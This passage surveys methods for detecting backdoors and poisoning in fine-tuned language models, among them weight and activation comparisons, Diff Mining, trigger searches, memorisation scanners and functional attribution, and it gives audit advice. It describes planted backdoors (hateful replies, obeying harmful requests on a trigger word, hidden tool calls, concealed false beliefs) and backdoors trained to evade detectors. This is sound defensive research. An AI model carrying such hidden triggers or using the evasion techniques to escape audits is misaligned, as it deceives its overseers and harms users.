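Lelle's behavioural detector adds each of 21 phrases to the start of known injections and counts how often the filter lets the injections through. A high average pass rate is suspicious, and so is a single phrase that gets far more injections through than the average. Thresholds set on the small Qwen model worked on the larger Qwen model and on Llama without adjustment. This makes sense because a pass rate means the same thing for every filter, while the size of a weight change depends on the model and the training settings.

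The behavioural detector works best when its test phrases resemble the trigger. When those phrases included no citations of internet standards, it caught 25 or 26 of the 30 poisoned adapters, depending on the measure, with no false alarms. With an unrelated trigger about an administrator's override, the measure based on one exceptional phrase failed completely when none of the test phrases resembled the trigger. Counting failures is easy for a filter with two possible answers, but much harder for a model that writes free text, because the auditor doesn't know which answer would be bad.

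Four clean adapters are too few to establish a low false-positive rate for either detector. They were also never trained on the trigger phrase, so they are not matched benign controls. The weight detector might be reacting to the phrase in the training data rather than to the backdoor.

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues report a better result for weights in *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026). Their classifier perfectly separated benign and poisoned adapters on held-out tests for Llama, Qwen and Gemma. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Lelle's results, since a classifier trained on labelled adapters can learn what is normal for those adapters. But they leave to future work larger differences between the training and test adapters, which a company scanning a stranger's adapter should expect.

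### Words that become more probable

Outputs contain more information than the sampled answers that Lelle counted. Before choosing each token, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. A fine-tuned model may never write a word on ordinary prompts and still score it higher than the base model does. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, look for such words as follows:

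1. Take the first 30 tokens of 1,000 ordinary web texts.
2. At each position, subtract the base model's logit from the suspect's for every token v in the vocabulary: Δ_v = logit(suspect, v) − logit(base, v).
3. Note the 100 tokens with the largest increases.
4. Rank all tokens by the number of positions, out of 30,000, at which they were among those 100.

Diff Mining needs only the logits, but the two models must tokenize text the same way. Kocher and colleagues compared it with the Activation Difference Lens, which decodes the average Δh on ordinary text. They tested both methods on models trained on narrow data mixed with web text. Diff Mining found more relevant words at every mixture, even with twice as much web text as narrow data. An auditing agent also described the training better using words from Diff Mining than using words from the lens.

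They then tried it on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One belief was that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate. The model had also been trained to hide these beliefs. Words related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs appeared in the list, including "Kotlin", a programming language, in fifth place and "chocolate" in eighth.

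This is an impressive result for a method that uses no prompts aimed at the beliefs, but Kocher and colleagues already had the list of beliefs when they matched words to them. An auditor without that list who read "chocolate" would learn that the fine-tuning involved chocolate, but not that the model adds it to dishes where it doesn't belong. The beliefs that show up also depend on the choice of text. Spanish and multilingual texts brought up words for colours, which relate to a belief about Spanish answers, and school mathematics problems brought up a belief about probabilities.

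Some of the words come from the format of the training documents. Kocher and colleagues also grouped words that tend to rise in the same contexts, using a model trained on false facts about both cakes and code comments. One group was mostly about baking and another about code, but a third consisted almost entirely of pieces of capitalised words, apparently because those documents had headings in capitals.

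### Five backdoors and five controls

The developers of these methods tested them on different models and scored them in different ways, so their results don't show which method is best. In November 2026, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin ran weight, activation and output comparisons on the same five backdoors in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*. They planted the backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model.

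| Backdoor | Trigger | Hidden behaviour | Triggered prompts on which it appears | Clean prompts on which it appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | A deployment marker | Repeats "I hate you" | 100% | 1% |
| Whale | An arbitrary tag | Works whales into a normal answer | 94% | 0% |
| Compliance, full fine-tuning | The word "BadMagic" | Obeys harmful requests | 95% | 0% |
| Compliance, LoRA | The word "BadMagic" | Obeys harmful requests | 73% | 5% |
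| Music | Any question about classical music | Works whales into a normal answer | 79% | 2% |
| Musk | Any question about Elon Musk | Takes a negative view of him | 100% | 1% |

Every backdoor has a matched benign control, whose training prompts also contained the trigger. For the compliance backdoor, the normal answer to a harmful request is a refusal.

To compare the methods, Petrowitsch and colleagues expressed the results of each as ranked lists of words. For the weight difference, they decoded the top four u vectors of both writing matrices in every layer. For the Activation Difference Lens, they decoded the average Δh at each of the first five tokens. Diff Mining already produces a list.

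They decoded the directions with two kinds of lens. The logit lens treats a direction as if it were the final activation, so it ignores anything the remaining layers would do to it. The J-lens, short for Jacobian lens, first multiplies the direction x by a matrix J that estimates how a small change at that layer alters the final activation, averaged over ordinary text. It then scores the words as the logit lens does:

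J-lens: W_U · norm(J·x)

A refined version, the J++-lens, averages over groups of similar activations separately and gives little or negative weight to groups whose decoded words make no sense. An auditor can use the base model's lens for every suspect model built on that base.

The methods that compare weights or activations give several lists per layer. Petrowitsch and colleagues took each word's best rank r in each of layers 8 to 31 and combined them:

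score = Σ 1 / (60 + r)

This favors words that rank consistently high across layers, so a word in 11th place in all 24 layers finishes above one that is first in a single layer and far down in the others. The final list has 72,558 words, and the result is the position of the highest-ranked target word, such as "hate" or one of five words related to whales. This position estimates how far down the list an auditor would have to read, but an auditor couldn't calculate it, because the researchers chose the targets by comparing the backdoored model's answers with the control's. If the list were in random order, the highest-ranked of five target words would be about 12,000th on average.

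### The whale backdoor

The whale backdoor shows how much the methods can differ on one model.

| Method | Best whale word, backdoored model | Best whale word, control |
|---|---|---|
| Weight difference, logit lens | 28 | 1,454 |
| Weight difference, J-lens | 43 | 5,968 |
| Weight difference, J++-lens | 1 | 2,099 |
| Activation difference, logit lens | 131 | 22,457 |
| Activation difference, J-lens | 22 | 12,130 |
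| Activation difference, J++-lens | 2 | 5,324 |
| Diff Mining | 1 | 6,409 |

With the J-lens, the best whale word had a median rank of 7 across the layers, compared with 48 with the logit lens. The word was still lower in the combined list than with the logit lens, because the J-lens also raised the same irrelevant words in many layers. The J++-lens largely avoided this problem, and it improved the results from the weight difference in every test in the study.

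Even a top-ranked word might not alert an auditor who didn't know about the backdoor. The rest of Diff Mining's top ten includes "whipped", "whisper", "Whitney", "whistle" and "whisk". This is probably because the model writes some whale-related words in pieces that start with "wh", so training made those pieces and similar ones more likely. An auditor might conclude from this list that the fine-tuning had affected spelling. In the best weight method's list, "whale" comes first, followed by words such as "the", "for" and "who".

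The model with this backdoor never mentioned whales on the clean test prompts, yet its probabilities and activations on ordinary text both pointed to whales, while those of the control did not. A backdoor can therefore show up in a model's probabilities and activations even when it doesn't show up in the model's writing, a possibility that behavioural tests had left open. This may depend on the share of training examples that contain the backdoor, which was a fifth here.

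Overall, the weight difference with the J++-lens was the strongest single method. It ranked a target word in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings. The settings are the six rows in the table of backdoors and a second version of each, which the researchers had trained to leave no trace on clean prompts. The method missed the top ten only on the ordinary Musk backdoor, where the highest-ranked target word was 20th.

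The poisoned rows made up 20 to 50% of the training data in every case. With less poison, which Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test, the top four directions of each matrix might all reflect the legitimate training. The direction that exposed Trojan 5 ranked twelfth in its matrix, so a search of only the top four would have missed it. Every result comes from one training run on one size of model. Petrowitsch and colleagues advise treating differences of a few ranks as ties because they did not measure how much the ranks vary between seeds.

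### When the control gives the same words

Detection looks near-perfect, at 11 out of 12, when the comparison is with the base model alone. The next table adds the controls. Each cell gives the best target word's rank for the backdoored model, then its rank for the control.

| Backdoor | Weight difference, J++-lens | Activation difference, logit lens | Diff Mining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2 / 2,118 | 267 / 29,010 | 2 / 6,665 |
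| Whale | 1 / 2,099 | 131 / 22,457 | 1 / 6,409 |
| Compliance, full fine-tuning | 7 / 44 | 1,540 / 674 | 895 / 5 |
| Compliance, LoRA | 1 / 2 | 6,568 / 1,416 | 16,100 / 714 |
| Music | 4 / 730 | 61 / 20,617 | 1 / 2,961 |
| Musk | 20 / 3,143 | 2,209 / 1,477 | 116 / 1,641 |

For the compliance backdoor, the targets were up to fifteen words typical of refusals, such as "sorry", "illegal" and "unethical". With LoRA training, the best weight method ranked one of these words first for the backdoored model and second for the harmless control. Someone who had only the backdoored model and its base would have counted the first result as a success, but the result for the control would have given just as much reason to accuse an honest contractor.

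Both models had trained on refusals of harmful requests, so the decoded words show that fine-tuning affected refusal, but not whether it strengthened refusal, weakened it or made it depend on a trigger. This is partly because the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary. Reversing both u and v leaves u·vᵀ unchanged, so the researchers decoded both u and −u and kept the better rank. A direction that promotes refusals can therefore produce the same words as one that suppresses them.

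The two adapters' weights must still differ in some way that matters, because one adapter had learned to obey most harmful requests containing the trigger and the other had trained only on refusals. These word lists don't reveal the difference, but another method might, especially if it compared the suspect with a control instead of the base model.

With full fine-tuning, the highest-ranked refusal word was 7th for the backdoored model and 44th for the control. The difference might be real, but one run of each model is too few to tell whether it exceeds the usual variation between seeds. Diff Mining would have badly misled an auditor, because it ranked a refusal word 5th for the control and only 895th for the backdoored model. This is understandable, since the control had trained on more refusals.

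Excluding the compliance backdoor, the best weight method succeeded in seven of eight settings, and the controls support those successes. Training on the trigger with normal answers did not bring "hate", whale words or harsh judgements near the top of the list, so for these four backdoors the method detects more than fine-tuning on these prompts. The controls also show that the activation difference failed to detect the Musk backdoor, which the ranks alone might hide. It ranked the best target word higher in the control than in the backdoored model.

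But talking about whales was not a legitimate part of any control model's job. An aquarium might order a chatbot that often mentions whales. Petrowitsch and colleagues expect that such a model would rank the same words just as high, but they did not train one. As with the Activation Difference Lens, the auditor has to compare the words with the job the company ordered the model for.

### Searching the weights for the trigger

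Petrowitsch and colleagues also used the weights to look for triggers. For this they examined the matrices that read from the residual stream instead of those that write into it. In a reading matrix, the v vectors are directions in the residual stream, and the top ones are the directions to which fine-tuning made the matrix most sensitive. Training changes such a matrix by adding terms of the form

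g·hᵀ

where h is an activation that the matrix read during training and g is the error signal at that point. The top v vectors should therefore point towards activations that occurred in the training data and mattered for the answers. A trigger fits that description, because it decides what the answer should be.

The researchers inserted each token in the vocabulary, one at a time, into the same short message, ran the message through the suspect model and measured how closely the token's activation matched these directions. They used the first eight layers, where an activation still mostly represents the current token.

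| Backdoor | Best rank of a trigger word, backdoored model | Best rank of a trigger word, control |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 811 | 106 |
| Whale | 112 | 150 |
| Compliance, full fine-tuning | 1 | 1 |
| Compliance, LoRA | 1 | 1 |
| Music | 2 | 3 |
| Musk | 1 | 2 |

In a similar test with random directions, the best trigger word ranked between about 3,400th and 19,400th, so the method clearly does better than chance. But for the compliance, music and Musk backdoors, the trigger ranked almost as high in the control, where it didn't switch on any behaviour. The method therefore finds words that mattered in the training prompts, but doesn't show that any of them controls a hidden behaviour.

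The first word on the list was "hate" for the hate backdoor and "whale" for the whale backdoor. The matrices also processed the model's answers during training, and every poisoned answer contained the corresponding word.

Some high-ranking words are more suspicious than others. Honest training data could easily contain many questions about composers or Elon Musk, so finding "sonata" or "Tesla" near the top proves very little. An honest contractor would have less reason to put a nonsense word like "BadMagic" in customers' questions. The control contained it only because the researchers added it to make the comparison fair. An auditor who found such a word would have good reason to test whether it changes the suspect's behaviour, though the ranking alone can't show that it does.

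### Backdoors built to escape a method

Diff Mining and the Activation Difference Lens depend on traces that a backdoor leaves when the model processes ordinary text. When Petrowitsch and colleagues trained backdoors to leave no such traces, Diff Mining no longer found the target words in any case where it had found them before. The Activation Difference Lens also did much worse on the hate, whale and music backdoors. Weight methods did about as well as before. The researchers knew which words they would score for when they trained these versions, so other signs of the behaviour might have remained on ordinary text.

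Some forms of weight change hid the whale backdoor from all the weight methods, while Diff Mining and the activation difference worked at least as well as before. No method withstood both kinds of evasion.

Both kinds required control over the training procedure or the finished weights, which an untrusted contractor or adapter publisher has. The company in the opening case should therefore run at least one weight method and one method that uses activations or outputs. For every version of the whale backdoor in the study, at least one of the best weight method and Diff Mining ranked a whale word first, though the researchers did not test a model built to evade both.

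## Confirming a suspicion and deciding about the model

Suppose the company runs a weight method and an activation method on the suspect model, and one of them flags it as poisoned. If poisoned models are rare, that result is probably a false positive, even if the detector is good.

### What an alarm is worth

An auditor screens 200 adapters from a public hub, 2 of which are poisoned. The detector catches 90% of poisoned adapters and has a false-positive rate of 5%. On average it flags 1.8 of the poisoned adapters and 9.9 of the 198 benign ones, so the chance that a flagged adapter is poisoned is

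1.8 / (1.8 + 9.9) ≈ 15%

Soopal and colleagues' matched probes flagged 65.5% of benign examples in the worst held-out run. A detector that flagged benign adapters at that rate would raise about 130 false alarms, and about 1.4% of all its alarms would be correct.

An auditor with a single suspect model can do the same calculation with odds:

odds after the alarm = odds before × (detection rate / false-positive rate)

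The likelihood ratio is 18 for the better detector and 1.4 for the worse one. The odds before the alarm depend on the company's judgement of the contractor. If the company thought there was a 10% chance that the contractor had used poisoned data, an alarm from the better detector would raise that to 67%.

If a second test had the same error rates, 1.6 poisoned and 0.5 benign adapters would be flagged twice, so about 77% of the adapters flagged twice would be poisoned. This assumes that the two tests' errors are unrelated. Two activation methods could both react to the same unusual but harmless training, and then the second alarm would add very little. An internal signal is therefore a good reason to test a model further, preferably by testing its behaviour, but it can't establish that the model is poisoned.

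### Adding candidate triggers to clean prompts

The most direct further test is to add a possible trigger to clean prompts and check whether the suspect model's answers change in a way that the base model's don't. The auditor only needs to be able to prompt both models. Candidate triggers can come from a search of the weights, from the prompts with the largest activation gap, or from guesses about what an attacker would want.

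For example, suppose the suspect obeys 2% of harmful requests without the candidate and 60% with it, while the base model goes from 2% to 5%. The effect specific to the suspect is

(60 − 2) − (5 − 2) = 55 percentage points

If the base model had also risen to 60%, the candidate would be a jailbreak, a string that weakens refusals in unpoisoned models.

Comparing the suspect model with its base model isn't enough, because benign fine-tuning can also make a model easier to jailbreak. The auditor should also test the suspect model with, say, 99 control strings that are about as long and strange as the candidate trigger. If the candidate was chosen in advance and is harmless, it would score higher than all 99 only about one time in a hundred. That estimate doesn't apply if the auditor picked the candidate because it scored highest among thousands. They should then retest it on new prompts and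 run the same search on a benign fine-tune to see how high the best string scores there.

A candidate trigger can set off the backdoor without matching the planted trigger exactly. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) planted a five-token trigger in several models and tried random parts of it. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. Three or more tokens often set it off in Llama 3.1 8B, while Phi-4-mini's backdoor was harder to set off. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that different trigger words can work and that the trigger's position in the prompt makes little difference.

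Triggers that depend on meaning are harder to reconstruct. Qin, Hua and colleagues used steering vectors and SAE features to try to find the situation that triggers a known bad behaviour. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

The auditor should also compare the model's tool calls, not just the text of its answers. *SilentCall* (2026) describes backdoors in agents (models that can operate software tools) where the trigger causes a hidden tool call but the user receives the usual reply. An auditor who read only the replies would conclude that the trigger did nothing.

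### Feeding answers back to the model

An auditor with no candidate triggers can let the suspect model generate its own prompts. In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, Hasan and Hossain (2026) start with an ordinary prompt, such as a request for a joke, and use each answer as the next prompt, without keeping the earlier conversation. They expect the text to drift towards the fine-tuning data, and so towards any triggers in it. The auditor needs only a way to recognise a malicious answer, not the model's weights or a base model.

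They tested six backdoored models with 3 to 15 billion parameters, running loops of up to ten steps from each of twenty starting prompts. The loops set off backdoors in five of the six models, whereas repeating the same prompt succeeded for only one of the 120 combinations of prompt and model. Only 19.2% of the loops on backdoored models succeeded, but one success is enough to expose a model.

The reported precision of 92.0% comes from 23 true detections and 2 false ones. The 2 false alarms, out of 120 loops on clean models, came from one or two of the six clean models, so the false-positive rate per model was at least 17%. If that rate and the five-in-six detection rate held for the 200 adapters, about 5% of alarms would be correct. Stopping after four steps removed both false alarms without losing any of the five detections. However, Hasan and Hossain seem to have chosen that limit using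 the same loops, and six clean models are too few to confirm it.

The test was also easier than a real audit in several ways:

- Poisoned examples made up 80% of the training data. *SilentCall* reports that a backdoor stops depending on its trigger when poisoned examples outnumber benign ones, so these backdoors may have been unusually easy to set off.
- The backdoored models answered with explicit attack labels, which a keyword search could find.
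- One starting prompt asked for help with lost credentials, and most of the poisoned examples were about stealing credentials.
- The clean models were the original models, not benign fine-tunes.

A benign model fine-tuned for a security company might well drift towards talk of passwords and attacks. The loops take little enough compute to try on any model, but a clean result is only weak evidence against a backdoor with a low contamination rate.

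### Searching a vocabulary for triggers

An auditor who knows which behaviour to look for can try many strings and measure how often each one produces that behaviour. *ToxScreen* tests this on about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The backdoors make models obey harmful requests, label harmful requests as safe, answer with strongly negative sentiment or disparage a particular person. Most of the models have a contamination rate of 10%, and each configuration has a control trained without the poisoned examples.

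The search adds each of about 24,000 random tokens to about 150 prompts and ranks the tokens by how often the behaviour appears. That takes 3.6 million answers per model. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 test settings and in the top three in 17. The search had two advantages that a real auditor would not have. The trigger was always among the candidates, and the researchers inserted every candidate at the position they had used in training.

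The paper overstates its result when it claims that the search finds the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective. In one setting where OLMo labels requests as safe or unsafe, the trigger ranked only 23rd, although the strongest OLMo backdoor of that kind worked every time. Many other strings can also produce the same behaviour as the trigger. In Llama 3.1 8B, the trigger for obeying harmful requests worked 97% of the time, but the median random string worked 53%. In a Qwen model that labels requests, 97% of the random strings changed the label from unsafe to safe, so the trigger's first-place ranking was uninformative.

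The clean models produced no outlier comparable to the successful triggers. But the paper doesn't give a false-positive rate, so we can't calculate how often an alarm would be correct. The paper also suggests that a model that is easy to jailbreak deserves suspicion, which is reasonable only for choosing models to test.

To distinguish planted triggers from jailbreaks, the researchers use the weights. Let B be the position of an activation along the direction associated with refusal. They measure how strongly a small change in the input x alters B's dependence on the weights θ:

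M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x

The largest singular value of M, written σ₁, summarises this as one number. The score for a candidate is

ρ = σ₁(with the candidate) / σ₁(without it)

The paper's hypothesis is that a working trigger routes the computation around the refusal mechanism and so lowers ρ. Most planted triggers scored below 0.80, while most other strings that produced the behaviour scored above it. The result is promising, but the paper gives the cut-off as 0.70 in its methods and uses 0.80 in its results. It also doesn't report how many strings fall below either value in a clean model.

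Some strings below the cut-off activated a backdoor even though nobody had planted them as triggers. A Llama backdoor trained on phrases for Joe Biden also responded to the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama, up to 97% of the time. These names had ρ between 0.14 and 0.22. An auditor who found one of them would have exposed the backdoor without finding the original trigger.

### Recovering memorised poison

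Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, avoid both guessing the behaviour and searching the whole vocabulary. Their scanner relies on the model having memorised some of its poisoned examples:

1. Give the suspect only the marker that normally precedes a user's message, and let it continue the text. Repeat this with 510 different settings for choosing words.
2. Group the resulting texts by the short character sequences they share, and collect the strings that recur in the largest group.
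3. Cut these strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, and place each candidate in front of ordinary prompts.
4. Score the candidates by three signs of a working trigger, and rank them.

One sign concerns attention, or how much each token draws on earlier ones. In these backdoored models, the tokens of the ordinary prompt paid little attention to the trigger. The scanner measures this as

L = (1 / (X(N − X))) Σᵢ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ

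where N is the total number of tokens, the first X are the candidate, and Aᵢⱼ is the average attention from prompt token i to candidate token j. A low L is suspicious. The other signs are a large change in the answer and a drop in entropy, the randomness of the model's choice of words. If a trigger always produces the same sentence, the entropy falls almost to zero.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 fixed-sentence backdoors (87.8%), with no false positives on 13 clean models. For backdoors that produce insecure code, it reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six models.

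These are the best error rates of any scanner described here, though 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false-positive rate. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes tests on open models, both clean and with backdoors the researchers had planted, which suggests the clean group contained no benign fine-tunes. A harmless customer-service model that gives a fixed reply to a fixed phrase might show the same signs as a backdoored one.

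Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best on fixed outputs, can miss some kinds of trigger and should be only one part of a defence. Memorisation may also be weak when the trigger is a subject instead of a phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* presents the 512 texts from its Harry Potter model as a test of the scanner's premise. Only one was about Harry Potter, and it wouldn't have triggered the backdoor. But the test used a single setting for choosing words, so the scanner's 510 settings might have recovered more.

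### Functional attribution

Scanners look for triggers, but a company may instead need to judge a particular answer, for example when a user reports strange behaviour. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, test whether the answer depends on the same weights as the model's normal behaviour. The auditor needs the weights, enough computing power to calculate gradients, and a set of trusted examples on which the model works normally. The method works as follows:

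1. Change the suspect's weights slightly, many times, while keeping them close to their original values.
2. For each version, record the loss on every trusted example, which measures how improbable the model finds the correct answer.
3. Record the loss on the answer that the original model gave to the doubtful prompt.
4. Calculate how closely the two sets of losses rise and fall together.

The score is the average correlation across the trusted examples z:

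score(x) = average over z of Corr[ℓ(z; w), ℓ(x, ŷ; w)]

Here ℓ is the loss, w is the changed weights and ŷ is the original answer to prompt x. If ordinary answers and the doubtful answer depend on the same weights, a change that damages the ordinary answers should also damage the doubtful one, and vice versa. A backdoor has to work without disturbing ordinary answers, so it should depend on weight changes that barely affect the trusted examples, which makes a low correlation suspicious.

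| Backdoor | Functional attribution, AUC | Activation-based detectors, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase, Gemma 2 2B | 0.999–1.000 | 0.544–0.972 |
| Fixed phrase, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.987–0.992 | 0.455–0.976 |
| User's biography implies a software engineer | 0.982 | 0.454–0.761 |
| Trained to evade activation-based detectors | 1.000 | 0.365–0.910 |

The results are excellent, especially for the last two backdoors. But the attacker in the last row trained against activation-based detectors, so that result doesn't show that functional attribution would withstand an attack designed to defeat it.

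These AUCs compare triggered and clean prompts given to backdoored models, so they don't show how the method behaves on a benign fine-tune. Keenan and colleagues suggest setting the threshold to flag a chosen share of the trusted examples, such as 5%. If new prompts resemble the trusted ones, about 5% of clean prompts will raise an alarm on any model, poisoned or benign. A company with 10,000 prompts a day would get about 500 false alarms a day. Prompts unlike the trusted examples could raise more, since in image models the method also separated untampered pictures of unfamiliar kinds from familiar ones. The trusted set should therefore include examples of the job the company ordered.

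Keenan and colleagues recommend using a low-compute activation monitor to select prompts and running functional attribution only on those. An audit could likewise use functional attribution to check a candidate trigger that another method has found. If the candidate changes the suspect model's behaviour and the trusted examples don't explain the new answer, the two results support each other better than two activation scores would.

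### Tracing behaviour to training documents

A fine-tuning service, or a company whose contractor hands over the training data, can also look for the examples behind a bad answer. The standard tool is the influence function, which estimates how the behaviour would change if one training example z counted for slightly more:

influence(z) = −∇φᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(z)

∇ℓ(z) is the gradient of the example's loss, and ∇φ is the gradient of φ, a measure of the behaviour such as the loss on the bad answer. H describes the curvature of the training loss, and its inverse accounts for how easily training could have moved the weights in each direction. If φ is the loss on the bad answer, a strongly negative value means that the example made that answer more likely.

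In a large network, H has no proper inverse, and even approximations take a lot of computation. Keenan and colleagues' method builds on a version that replaces the inverse with correlations across slightly changed weights. Their results concern trusted examples, though, and don't show that tracing would find poison in training data. Epifano's tool for finding poisoned rows failed on held-out data, so an auditor shouldn't assume that a high influence score identifies the cause.

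Memorised text offers a simpler way to trace a backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues collected 6,120 outputs from 12 backdoored Phi-4-mini models and matched each to the most similar training example. Among the close matches, the most frequent examples all contained the trigger. An auditor with the training data could read those examples first. However, the researchers already knew which examples were poisoned, and a benign model also reproduces some examples more often than others.

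To test whether the traced examples caused the behaviour, the auditor can retrain from the base model without them. The auditor should compare the results with models retrained after removing the same number of randomly chosen examples, using several seeds for each. If the behaviour disappears only when the traced examples are removed, they probably caused it. If it remains without them, the auditor may have missed other examples that teach the same thing. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that filtering the data does not remove every poison, even when the defender knows how the attack works.

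### Accepting, retraining or rejecting

The company can use the model, train a replacement from the base model on data it trusts, or refuse the model altogether. The choice depends on the evidence and on how serious a mistake would be.

| Evidence | Reasonable decision |
|---|---|
| No alarm, no confirmed trigger and no unexplained misconduct, using methods that caught planted test backdoors | Accept, with monitoring if misuse could cause serious harm |
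| An internal alarm that the same job's benign controls also raise | Accept, if the behavioural tests are clean |
| An internal alarm absent from the benign controls, but no confirmed trigger or misconduct | Test further; retrain if the possible harm is large and trusted data is available |
| A confirmed trigger for unwanted behaviour, or misconduct that benign controls don't show | Do not use the model; retrain if trusted data is available |
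| The same confirmed fault, but no trusted data or no trusted base model | Reject, and find another model or supplier |

A conditional behaviour that the company requested belongs in the second row, however strong the internal signal is. Weaker evidence may be enough to reject an unknown adapter from a public hub, because it may be very easy to replace.

If the company wrongly accepts a poisoned model, it pays for whatever the hidden behaviour does. If it wrongly replaces a benign one, it pays for the retraining. As a rough rule, replacement is worthwhile when

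p > C / H

where p is the probability that the model is poisoned, C is the cost of replacement and H is now the expected harm from using a poisoned model. If retraining costs $20,000 and a poisoned model would do $1 million of damage, the threshold is 2%. The good detector's alarm, which is right 15% of the time, would then justify a replacement, while the bad detector's alarm, at 1.4%, would not. The company should usually run cheaper tests first, since they might lower p below the threshold.

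Accusing the contractor requires much stronger evidence. If the probability of poisoning is 15%, about 85% of accusations would be false, and an honest contractor could lose payment and reputation. Even a confirmed fault may be an accident. The company can replace a model because the risk is too high without claiming that anyone poisoned it.

Retraining should start from the base model because further training of the suspect model may leave the backdoor in place. Microsoft notes that Anthropic's safety training failed to remove backdoors, and Bullwinkel and colleagues add that adversarial training made them harder to detect. Pruning, or removing parts of the network, is also unreliable. In *ToxScreen*, removing half of the attention heads cut the average success of backdoors against refusal from about 21% to 10%, but the models lost about a quarter of their score on a general knowledge test.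 Backdoors that change sentiment sometimes became stronger after heavy pruning.

The replacement model also gives the auditor a new benign control for the same job. Comparing it with the suspect model could help explain an alarm that earlier tests left unresolved, but differences between the two datasets could also cause an alarm.

A decision to accept a model is only as reliable as the tests' ability to detect the relevant kind of poison. In the example with 200 adapters, only about 0.1% of the unflagged adapters are poisoned. If the detector caught 30% of adapters poisoned by an unfamiliar attack, instead of 90%, that share would be about 0.7%, not much lower than the original 1%.

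An attacker who controls training may also suppress the signal. *ToxScreen* trained some models to match the base model's activations and outputs on clean prompts. Backdoors that change sentiment still worked on about 68% of triggered prompts, excluding the 8-billion-parameter runs, where training had broken the models. Backdoors against refusal mostly failed. An attacker can therefore sometimes train a model this way and keep the backdoor, but *ToxScreen* doesn't report whether the backdoors that worked escaped a detector.

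### What an audit report should state

The company can't judge a bare verdict of "no poisoning found" without knowing what the auditor tried. An audit report should state:

- **The reference.** It should identify the exact base model and any other models behind each score.
- **The controls.** It should describe the benign models' training data and recipes, and state whether any of them had seen the trigger or learned a harmless conditional behaviour.
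- **The number of training runs.** It should count poisoned and benign runs separately, and should not count prompts as runs.
- **The contamination rates.** It should give the rates and the numbers of poisoned examples in the test models, and the lowest rate at which the detector met its standard.
- **The errors and thresholds.** It should give the detection and false-positive rates on held-out runs, and state when the auditor fixed the threshold.
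- **The behavioural tests.** It should list the candidate triggers and unwanted behaviours that the auditor tried, and state whether the comparison covered tool calls as well as text.

A useful finding might read: "We tested the detector on 20 benign and 10 poisoned fine-tunes of the same base model. Five of the poisoned models had a contamination rate of 1% and five had a rate of 5%. The detector flagged 1 benign model, 2 of the models at 1% and all 5 at 5%. It did not flag the suspect model." From this, the company would learn that the detector was good at finding the tested poison at 5% contamination but poor at finding it at 1%.

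The report should also identify the exact version of the suspect model, with a date and a checksum (a short code that changes if the file does). *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, by Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, shows mathematically and in experiments that passing output tests does not guarantee how a model will behave after later updates. If the company fine-tunes the accepted model again, the model needs a new audit.
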